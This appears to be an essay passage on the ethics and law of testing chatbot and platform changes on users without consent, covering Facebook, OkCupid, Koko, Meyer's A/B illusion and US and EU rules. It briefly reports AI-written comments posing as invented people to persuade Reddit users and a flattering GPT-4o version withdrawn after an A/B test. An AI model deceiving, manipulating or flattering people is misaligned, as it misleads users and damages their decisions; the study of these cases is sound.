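If a company asks users before testing a change on them, they can judge for themselves whether to take part. But people who know the purpose of a test may behave differently, and those who agree to join may differ from those who don't. Asking about every test would also be impractical. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer reports that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and that a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was in about fifteen experiments on any given day.

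### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects posts by a user's friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's identifier, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. Each group had its own control group, from which the software hid a similar share of posts at random. Hidden posts stayed visible on the friend's own page.

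When the software hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. A 0.1-point fall is one fewer positive word in a thousand, and the people who posted wrote about 200 words each that week. Kramer and colleagues argued that effects this small still matter on a network of Facebook's size, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The study counted words, so it can't show how anyone felt. The average effect was tiny, but a few people who were already unwell could have been affected more.

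The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules for research on people, but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Many users complained of "human experimentation", and the American Marketing Association reports that the complaints grew so loud that Kramer apologised.

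The dating site OkCupid caused similar anger with an experiment that told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm had judged that they were not. *The problem with OKCupid is the problem with the social web* argues that Facebook either showed a friend's post as written or hid it, whereas OkCupid changed the information it displayed. This distinction also matters for chat assistants. An assistant that tells a man his anger is justified is closer to OkCupid, because the company's software is making a claim that he may act on.

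### Koko and the University of Zurich

Koko ran an online service where people in distress exchanged supportive messages with other users. In January 2023 its co-founder, Robert Morris, wrote on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support composed with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, under human supervision. He reported that people rated these messages higher than messages humans wrote alone, but that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Koko withdrew the feature.

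Critics objected that Koko had tried an unproven method on people who might be at risk, without telling them a machine was involved. Morris then said the feature had been opt-in and that everyone had known about it while it was live. This is hard to reconcile with his first account, in which people learned about the machine later. Also, helpers agreeing to use a writing tool does not mean that the recipients have consented.

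The Zurich researchers deliberately hid their experiment. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes accounts that posed as invented people, including a trauma victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers also had the AI tailor its replies to guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location, without seeking approval for the change. They falsely told the language models that the users had given informed consent.

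After the study ended, the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit had removed. They defended themselves by saying that no precedent existed, but Alpert and Adams point out that OpenAI had run a similar study with the same forum by recruiting testers to evaluate posts. Alpert and Adams also criticise the method, which did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the users the AI persuaded may have been other AI programs.

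### Whether it matters that a test is "research"

The Zurich study was research because it sought general knowledge about persuasion, and the people on the forum were not customers of the university. Koko tested a feature of its own product. In Meyer's view, Facebook's experiment was both research and a product test, because the company learned from it how its feed affected users and the results also contributed to a debate in psychology. She notes that US rules define research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. Facebook could therefore have described the same week of hidden posts as quality improvement if it had written the results up differently or not published them.

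A person whose Facebook feed lost cheerful posts ran the same risk whether the test was called research or quality improvement, so the label cannot settle whether Facebook should have asked her. The purpose of a test does affect who benefits. In basic research, participants take the risk and other people benefit later, whereas regular users of a product may benefit when the company improves it. In the handbook chapter, Meyer also warns that if critics demand consent only for research, companies will run the same tests as quality improvement and the public will learn less about them. A rule about consent should therefore depend on what a test does to people and who benefits, whatever the company calls it.

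### Reasons to ask

The most general reason to ask users is autonomy, a person's right to make her own decisions. Meyer argues that random assignment normally violates autonomy only when people have a right to choose between the versions outside the experiment. That limit is fair for most software, since users have no right to choose where a button goes. Users of a chat assistant have a stronger claim to be asked in two situations. Some have already made a choice, such as selecting a longer thinking time or telling the assistant to be blunt, and a test could override it. Others are using the assistant to make a decision about their own lives, and a change in its advice can affect that decision.

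People also can't refuse or guard against a risk they don't know about. If the man knew that the assistant had just begun to respond differently to family quarrels, he might give its advice less weight or talk to a friend first.

The company has more power than the user. It chooses the versions, what to measure and what to do with the result. The user can leave but can't negotiate the terms of service. Meyer concedes that when one company has a monopoly, or all its competitors set the same terms, even a user who understands the terms may have no meaningful choice. In a related objection to her work, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers, and that without notice outsiders can't tell those tests from the harmless ones.

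Finally, a random sample includes vulnerable people. Suppose one user in a hundred is in a serious personal crisis during the week of a test. A treatment arm of 50,000 would then include about 500 of them. A doctor enrolling patients in a trial can turn away someone too ill to take part, but a feature flag set to 1% selects users by a hash that takes no account of their condition.

### Meyer's "A/B illusion"

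Meyer (2015) thinks much of the anger about corporate experiments is a mistake. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* uses the term "A/B illusion" for the belief that randomly assigning users to two versions is more suspicious than giving everyone one of them untested.

Her example is a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. The company already sends a letter about its savings scheme, and she suspects that adding what colleagues of a similar age save would encourage people who save little. Nobody would expect her to ask permission before sending the new letter to everyone. But savings might rise or fall for other reasons, so she would not know whether the letter had helped. She can find out by sending each version to a random half of the staff. Every employee still receives a letter that she could have sent to everyone without asking, so it is odd to object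 only when she tries to learn which one works.

The numbers in the invented case support her. Releasing an untested default to everyone would expose 10 million people, 200 times as many as the treatment arm of a 1% test. The company is also more likely to discover that a default is harmful if it has a control arm for comparison.

In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a change affects the people who receive it. Secrecy must be necessary for valid data, not just convenient. Even within those limits, the argument depends on three premises.

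**Both versions must be acceptable in themselves.** Meyer considers a News Feed designed to swing an election. An A/B test could measure how well it worked, but Facebook should not run such a feed at all. The maker's original default is also unacceptable because it breaks the maker's own rule, and giving it to only 50,000 people doesn't change that.

**It must be uncertain which version is better for users.** Medical researchers call it "equipoise" when the relevant experts, as a group, don't know which treatment is better for patients. Many ethicists regard equipoise as a condition for a randomised trial, although others dispute this. A company can easily mistake uncertainty about a metric for equipoise. For example, its staff may be unsure whether flattery raises ratings but confident that it is bad for people, in which case they already believe one version is better for users.

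**The company must use the results for the users' benefit.** Meyer's counterexample comes from Caesars, the casino company. Gary Loveman, who ran it, suspected that gamblers couldn't tell a slot machine that kept 5% of their money from one that kept 7%. He put both kinds on the casino floor, and customers used them equally often. The 7% machines earned 40% more gross profit, so Caesars adopted that rate throughout its casinos. The experiment was well designed, but Caesars used what it learned from its customers to take more of their money.

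A chat company can fail the same condition less obviously, because people's immediate wishes can conflict with what they want for themselves. Meyer's example is someone who wants a second dessert but also wants to stay healthy. Similarly, the man may enjoy hearing that he is right about his sister but still want, on reflection, to stay on speaking terms with her. A test that measures only whether he returns to the assistant would miss that second wish.

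Even when all three premises hold, Meyer's argument shows only that testing a change on users without asking them is no worse than launching it untested without asking them. The launch itself may not have been acceptable without notice. Meyer recognises this, and says that for some innovations society should forbid untested launches or require trials in small groups first, as it does for drugs.

The maker can also leave the assistant as it is. Users know the current version and have learned how far to trust it, so only the new default introduces an unfamiliar risk. Meyer would reply that the current version may be doing harm that nobody has measured. That is a good reason to study it, but a weaker reason to study it secretly.

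I think her argument implies that the company should give people in the test at least as much notice as they would deserve if it gave the new version to everyone. Calling the release an experiment does not change this duty.

### What experiments on public attitudes found

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues later tested whether the illusion exists by running 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read a short scenario about a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

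The first study had 413 participants, who read about a hospital director trying to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that he printed the precautions on the doctors' badges, and they rated this 3.93 on average. Others read that he put up posters, which averaged 4.35. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and this averaged 2.74. The experiment's average rating was 0.94 standard deviations below the badge's and 1.32 below the poster's. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's *d*, and both gaps are large.

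Another 2,270 people read stories on seven other subjects. They rated the experiment significantly lower than the policies in six, with an average *d* of 0.44, and showed no clear difference in the seventh, about basic income. In the story about the design of self-driving vehicles, 28% objected to the experiment, while 11.5% and 19% objected to the two policies. Healthcare providers reacted to two medical stories much as the public did, with effects of 0.86 and 0.87.

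The effect size (*d*) varied a good deal. It was 0.96 for a story about blood pressure drugs in which a doctor either gave all his patients the same drug or randomly assigned each of them one of two. It fell to 0.64 when the story was set in a walk-in clinic where the drug already depended on which doctor was free. In a repeat on a mobile survey platform, it was only 0.15 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

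In the four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of participants who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about one policy imposed on everybody. None of the stories mentioned consent.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, concluded the opposite, that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. The three researchers also challenged the analysis by Meyer's group in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019). They tested seven of the nine scenarios and reported that a correction removed the effect in all seven.

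The statistical problem arises because people disagree about which policy is worse. Suppose that Ann gives the badge 5 and the poster 3, while Ben gives the badge 3 and the poster 5. Each policy averages 4. If both judge the experiment by the part they like less, each gives it 3. The experiment then appears a full point worse than either policy, although neither Ann nor Ben dislikes it more than its worst part. In general, if *a* and *b* are one person's ratings of the two policies,

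average of min(*a*, *b*) ≤ min(average of *a*, average of *b*)

The 2019 studies showed each participant only one decision, so they couldn't compare a person's view of the experiment with the same person's view of the policies. Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, ran five new studies to resolve the dispute in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020). Each participant rated both the policies and the experiment, and the researchers specified their analysis in advance. They found that people can object to an experiment even when they approve of giving either version to everyone.

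The later design suits the question better and gives good reason to believe that some people object to experiments as such. The proportion who do must depend on the subject and wording, since the gaps in the 2019 studies ranged from very large to negligible. None of those stories concerned a chat assistant, so a developer can't use them to predict how its users would react.

A company can use surveys to learn what its users expect, what they will object to and where its explanations fail. Meyer notes that many people complained about the Facebook study without realising that an algorithm had always selected the posts in their feed. A company that finds a misunderstanding like that before a test can correct it.

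Surveys can't settle what is right. People who object to a test but accept an untested launch seem inconsistent, and they could resolve this either by dropping their objection to the test, as Meyer hopes, or by demanding a say in launches too. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy. Majority approval also wouldn't permit a company to expose a vulnerable minority to serious harm.

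### Polonioli's framework and the ways of asking

Polonioli and colleagues (2023) set out a governance framework for companies that want to do more than the law requires. They take four principles from medical ethics: respecting people's own choices (autonomy), not treating groups unjustly (fairness), not harming people (non-maleficence), and doing them some good (beneficence). The principles have no fixed order of priority, so a company has to explain how it weighed them when they conflicted.

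The framework distinguishes changes that users can see, such as a new button, from changes to the underlying algorithms. Polonioli and colleagues want companies to prioritize informed consent for algorithm changes because users can't detect them. They also consider it riskier to test a change to a system's goal than a change to a setting that leaves the goal the same.

To put the principles into practice, they suggest that

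- each test should have a short public record, with answers to 15 questions about its purpose, design and risks;
- a review board of employees and outsiders should examine tests that carry more than minimal risk;
- participants in risky tests should get compensation, in money or in kind;
- companies should screen out vulnerable people, as clinical trials do.

Under this scheme, Facebook would have had to get informed consent from participants in the emotion study and compensate them, but it could change a page layout without doing either.

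The framework is a useful guide to what reviewers should discuss, but parts of it fit chat assistants badly. Users can't see nearly any change to a model, even one that trims a sentence from each reply, so a concern with hidden changes would apply to almost everything the developer does. The distinction between changing a goal and adjusting a setting is more helpful. Switching the default from siding with the user in a quarrel to helping him think about it changes the goal.

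To screen out people in crisis, a chat company would have to infer their mental state from private conversations. If it excluded them from the test and then released the change to everyone, the most vulnerable users would receive a version that nobody had tested on people like them. One weakness of the proposal for review boards is that it lets the company's own members approve a test if the outside members take too long.

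Asking users to complete a full consent form for each test would be unworkable at the scale of Google or Bing. Meyer's handbook chapter describes an alternative, "broad consent", in which people agree once to certain kinds of future study without learning the details of each. She suggests separate, clearly labelled research terms, with a short quiz to check that people have understood them. This is much better than a clause buried in general terms that almost nobody reads. But broad consent covers only the kinds of test that the company has described, so a user who agreed to comparisons of page layouts hasn't agreed to a change in the advice she gets about her family.

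Unlike an opt-out, an opt-in also protects users who never hear about a change. In 2016 the note-taking company Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its automated features, unless users opted out. After protests, it reversed the policy and required users to opt in.

The request can sometimes be simple. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests that doctors tell patients they don't know whether treatment A or B is better and ask if the patients would help find out. A chat company could make a similar request in two sentences.

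### A graded rule

The reasons for and against asking users vary in strength with the change, so a single rule would be too strict for most tests or too lax for a few. The following scale has five grades.

| Grade | When it is appropriate | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | A technical repair that leaves the substance of the assistant's answers and actions unchanged | Releases it in stages and watches for faults |
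| General notice | A low-risk, reversible change, when both versions are acceptable and the aim is to serve users | States plainly, outside the terms of service, what kinds of test it runs and what it measures |
| Opt-out | A change that could affect how people make personal decisions, or that mainly benefits the company, when any likely harm is minor and reversible | Tells users before the test begins and lets them stay on the old version with one step |
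| Opt-in | A change that could cause serious or lasting harm, or that overrides a choice the user has made | Includes only people who have understood the risk and agreed |
| Do not test | A version that would be wrong to give to anyone, or a test on people who can't give meaningful consent to a serious risk | Drops the version, or learns about it without exposing them |

The developer should start with the strictest grade, at the bottom of the table, and move up only when that grade doesn't apply. If its reviewers disagree about the risk, it should use the stricter of the two grades, because the company gains from a lenient answer but the user is harmed if that answer is wrong. The grades concern ethics, and the law may require more. None of them provides for the agreement of people outside the test, such as the sister, so the developer has to consider risks to them when deciding whether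 a change is low-risk.

Notice doesn't have to reveal the hypothesis. The developer can say that it is comparing two ways of responding to questions about personal relationships, without saying which behaviour it hopes to see. If even that would spoil a low-risk test, it can give only general notice and explain the test to participants afterwards. Meyer supports this kind of debriefing. She also thinks that if a company runs a test without consent and then ignores an important result, it should sometimes publish that result so that users can decide what to do.

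Companies have to watch for pressure when they recruit for an opt-in test. Meyer observes that employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so staff who try a risky default are volunteers only if they can decline without consequences.

### Applying the rule to three changes

Suppose first that the maker wants to shorten the assistant's answers by a fifth. Some people will prefer this and others will miss the detail, and the maker doesn't know which group is larger. Anyone who wants more can ask for it. General notice is enough, as long as the test leaves out people who have set their own preferred length.

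Two facts could change that answer. If the maker's aim is to spend less on computing, the change disadvantages users for the company's benefit, and they should be able to opt out. If the shorter answers drop warnings about medicines, the change affects safety and needs a stricter grade. OpenAI's withdrawn update to o4-mini, which was supposed to improve the length of replies, shows that this kind of change can have unintended effects.

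For the family quarrel, the original default belongs in the last row of the table, since the maker's own rule forbids it.

The maker should first try the milder default with volunteers, because nobody yet knows whether acknowledging the hurt will calm people or encourage them to break with a relative, and a broken relationship may not heal. The volunteers should know this before they agree. If their experience suggests that serious harm is unlikely, the maker can move to a staged release with an opt-out. A notice at the start of a conversation could say that the assistant is trying a new way of discussing personal disputes and offer a button to keep the old one. Some people will press it, so the results will apply only to those who stayed. This loses some information, but the maker can report how many left and limit its claims accordingly.

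Suppose the maker wants to A/B test the assistant's crisis responses, which it gives when someone mentions suicide or appears to be in danger. The current reply gives a helpline number at once, and the new one first asks several questions. The maker should not run this test on live users, with or without notice. A mistake could lead to a death, which a rollback would not undo. The maker also cannot rely on a consent button, because a person in acute distress may be unable to weigh the risk and may press whatever lets the conversation continue.

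Meyer's argument is strongest here, because the current reply may be failing people, and refusing to study it would leave them with an untested practice. But the maker can study it in other ways. Clinicians can review both replies using constructed conversations, and people who have been through a crisis can comment on the replies. A supervised study can recruit participants who agree while they are well and have a human to turn to if they become distressed. If this evidence clearly favours the new reply, the maker should give it to everyone who needs it and has no reason to keep a control group on the worse one. It may still release the new reply over a few hours to catch technical faults.

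The developer should also check whether other tests accidentally change crisis responses. For example, a developer that measured only how OpenAI's router change of late 2025 affected speed would have missed its effect on conversations that showed signs of distress.

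## Finding out what the law requires

In October 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law requiring companies to get users' consent before testing a changed chatbot on them. Narrower laws cover some tests, depending on who runs the test, what the company has promised, which data it reads and how old the users are. A lawyer for the company would probably first ask whether the test counts as research on human subjects.

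### Research on human subjects

The Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46) is a set of US federal regulations that protects people who take part in research. Researchers bound by it must normally get each participant's informed consent. They must also get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of studies. The current version of the rule has applied since January 2019.

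Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* gives the regulation's definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* adds that the investigator must also get information about a living person by intervening or interacting with them, or must use identifiable private information. An A/B test of a chat assistant is systematic and involves intervening with living people. It is less clear whether the test is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, since a team that only wants to choose a default is learning about its own product.

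The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so it normally doesn't cover a product test that a company pays for itself.

Working with a university can change whether a study needs ethics review, because many universities review all their staff's research, whoever funds it. Cornell avoided reviewing the Facebook emotion study by treating the experiment as Facebook's own. *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (The Laboratorium, 2014) recounts how two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, attacked that reasoning in a letter to the federal office that oversees research ethics.

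Maryland's law is wider than the federal regulations. The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, forbids anyone to conduct research using a human subject except in accordance with those regulations. This applies to all such research, including research the regulations would not otherwise cover. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the law took effect on October 1, 2002, and applies regardless of the source of funding. Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2002*, a 2026 edition, has the same prohibition.

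In 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law. According to MediaPost, they said the companies had not told users about the experiments, disclosed the risks or let people opt out. Their argument depends on the claims that the experiments were research and that Maryland had removed the funding limit that would otherwise have excused a private company. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann complained more broadly that academics running similar experiments at a university would typically have needed both consent and IRB approval. The state's attorney general promised to review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, but no court appears to have ruled on them.

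Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading would put very basic product changes in all sorts of industries at risk of breaking the law. I think the objection goes too far. The statute expands who must follow the federal rules, but on its natural reading it keeps the federal definition of research, and a test to pick a button colour isn't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The hard cases are tests that lead to both a product decision and a scientific paper, as Meta's study of heart reactions did.

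Even if the Maryland statute covers a test, the company might not have to ask every user for consent. It would still need an IRB, but the federal regulations let the IRB waive consent when the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and waiving consent would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Enforcement is also limited. The 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health* lets the attorney general seek an injunction, but not after a federal agency has decided that no investigation is warranted.

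### Unfair or deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to most US companies, whether or not a test counts as research. It prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and leaving out a fact can be enough. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
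- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

These definitions are settled, but how they apply to secret A/B tests is not. Grimmelmann and Henry also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, arguing that psychological experiments on consumers without informed consent or oversight can be both deceptive and unfair. Facebook's data policy supported their argument, because the company added "research" to it only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The FTC never brought a case over the study.

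An unfairness claim would be difficult to make if a change to a chatbot only upset users. They can't avoid a change they don't know about, but the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm will not ordinarily count as substantial injury. A test that cost users money or damaged their health would be easier to challenge. Deception may be the stronger claim when a company has published a specification. If the company says its assistant won't flatter people and then secretly tests a version that does, the FTC can compare that statement with how the assistant behaved.

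On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release, especially effects on children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents about risks and data. Its published list of topics does not include whether users agree to experiments. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they impose no new rules on testing. But a company that runs live tests without tracking harm would have had a poor answer to the questions about monitoring.

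### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some live tests, but only of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 60 originally covered the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. Software that ranks job applicants would usually qualify.

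A provider that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it must send a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider can normally treat the plan as approved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can demand the deletion of their data.

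Article 61 requires participants to consent freely before a test begins, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*. The provider must first explain the test's nature, objectives and duration, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Accepting general terms of service would not meet this standard.

Neither article usually applies to an ordinary chatbot update, for two reasons. First, Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, and a general assistant is not intended for hiring or border control. The answer would change if the maker sold its assistant to employers for screening candidates. Second, Article 60 covers only testing that takes place before a system goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's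 definition of placing on the market as the first time a provider makes a system available in the EU. An assistant that people already use is therefore already on the market. Even if a new model under an old name counted as a new system, that would not make it high-risk.

The rest of the Act still applies to live tests. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but the exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 5, in force since February 2, 2025, bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to say which version.

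The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment extends Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft, and keeps the consent requirement. Neither change covers general chatbots.

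The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for those in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. It does not postpone Articles 60 and 61, so they have applied since August 2, 2026. But it does postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so how a provider should use Article 60 before December 2027 is open to argument.

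### Assessing risk before a release

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to regulating ordinary updates. Article 34, as quoted in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Digital Services Act* (2022), requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks every year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. This applies to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

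On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes it as the first AI chatbot on the list and reports that its search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they were not yet binding in October 2026.

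The law can also apply to AI features built into platforms already on the list. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, partly to find out whether the company had assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot's functions before deploying them on the platform.

It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to its search function. The Commission, quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. Some conversations, such as one about a family quarrel, may involve no search.

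The DSA also doesn't define a "critical impact". The risks that a designated service must assess include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, so a new way of handling suicidal users is likely to have one, while a slightly shorter answer is not. Changes in tone fall somewhere in between. On the plain wording, a designated company can't treat releasing the function to the first 1% of users as its risk assessment, because that release is already a deployment.

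### Reading the conversations

To run an A/B test, a company has to record which version each person got and analyse what they did with it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this. It has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act leaves it largely intact. For each purpose, the company needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, three of which are plausible.

The company could claim that it must analyse the conversations to perform its contract with users. But the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said in its 2019 guidelines that improving a service or developing new functions is generally not necessary to perform a contract.

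**Consent.** Users must give it freely, for a specific purpose, and be able to withdraw it. A clause in the general terms isn't enough.

**Legitimate interests.** The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' interests don't override it. This is the most likely legal basis for an unannounced test. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's data processing, because it was very extensive and users could not reasonably have expected it. The court's doubt was greater when the user was a child. A chat company could more easily justify counting thumbs-up ratings than letting staff read what users write about their marriages.

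Article 9 requires a further ground, often explicit consent, for processing data that reveal health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, all of which come up in chats. The company must also tell users what it does with their data and let them object to processing based on legitimate interests. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, separate from the Omnibus on AI, that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when developing AI.

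The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's privacy law requires companies to tell people why they collect data, but it doesn't make them find a legal basis for each purpose.

EU contract law also restricts changes to digital services that consumers receive in exchange for money or, in many cases, personal data. The rules are in Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive and have applied since January 2022. If a change goes beyond keeping the service in the condition the contract promised, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason, and the company must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse for her in more than a minor way, she must get advance notice and can end the contract, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. It is arguable whether a change in a chatbot's manner counts as this kind of modification,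 but the case is strong for a paying user who loses a feature she relied on.

### Minors and companion chatbots

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US federal law, covers services that are directed at children under 13 or whose operators know that children under 13 use them. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information, even in a test.

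The states have moved faster to regulate the chatbots themselves. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

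Washington's HB 2225, enacted in 2026, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable steps against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment. An A/B test of a warmer, more flattering default could conflict with this rule.

These laws don't prohibit A/B tests as such, but they set a minimum for every arm. A company in California can compare two ways of referring a suicidal user to help, but it can't leave one arm without a referral procedure. The laws are less clear about which products they cover. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An assistant with a long memory and a friendly manner might qualify, even if its maker sells it for office work.

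### The DETOUR Act

US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019. It would have prohibited large online services from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. It would also have required each company to have an independent review board approve such experiments, and to tell users regularly about tests meant to increase engagement.

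The 2019 bill applied to services with more than 100 million monthly users, and it defined behavioural research so broadly that it would very probably have covered a comparison of two chatbot personalities. The senators reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. None of the three versions became law, so the bill creates no legal duty, but a lawyer can cite it as a model for a company's own policy.

### The maker's test in the United States and the EU

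The maker now plans to try its milder default on volunteers and then release it in stages with an opt-out. In the United States, the volunteer study is more likely than the staged release to count as research, although it treats people better. If the maker designs the study to learn how AI advice affects families and intends to publish the findings, the study would need IRB review under Grimmelmann's reading of the Maryland statute. The volunteers' consent would meet only part of the federal rules. A staged release meant only to choose a default is probably outside the statute.

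The notice at the start of each conversation removes most of the argument that the release is deceptive. The maker would have faced much more legal risk if it had secretly run its original 1% test after publishing a rule against taking sides. It should also exclude known minors and leave its procedure for suicidal users unchanged in both test groups, whether or not its assistant counts as a companion.

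In the EU, Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act don't apply, because the assistant is already on the market and isn't high-risk. With 10 million weekly users worldwide, the maker is very unlikely to reach the DSA's threshold. The button that keeps the old version helps the maker comply with the Digital Content Directive, since users who press it lose nothing.

Data protection is the hardest part. The maker wants to count how many people answer the question about the sister's reasons, and software can do that without anyone reading the replies. Legitimate interests may well cover this count. But the maker's stopping rule depends on reviewers reading real quarrels to look for replies that encourage a threat. In one of these, the brother may mention that his sister refused the loan because she is ill. This is health data about someone who has no account and has seen no notice, and he can't consent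 on her behalf. The maker should use software to remove details about other people before a reviewer sees the text, and have its data protection lawyer approve the procedure before the first stage begins.

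## Choosing what to measure

Before the maker releases its milder default, it has to choose which metric it will use to decide whether to continue the release. It could count thumbs-up ratings, people who come back the next day, or people who answer the question about the sister's reasons. It will keep versions that do well on the chosen metric and drop the others, so the choice shapes how the assistant behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in its A/B test, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

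### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, on May 2, a longer explanation that describes its review sequence. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

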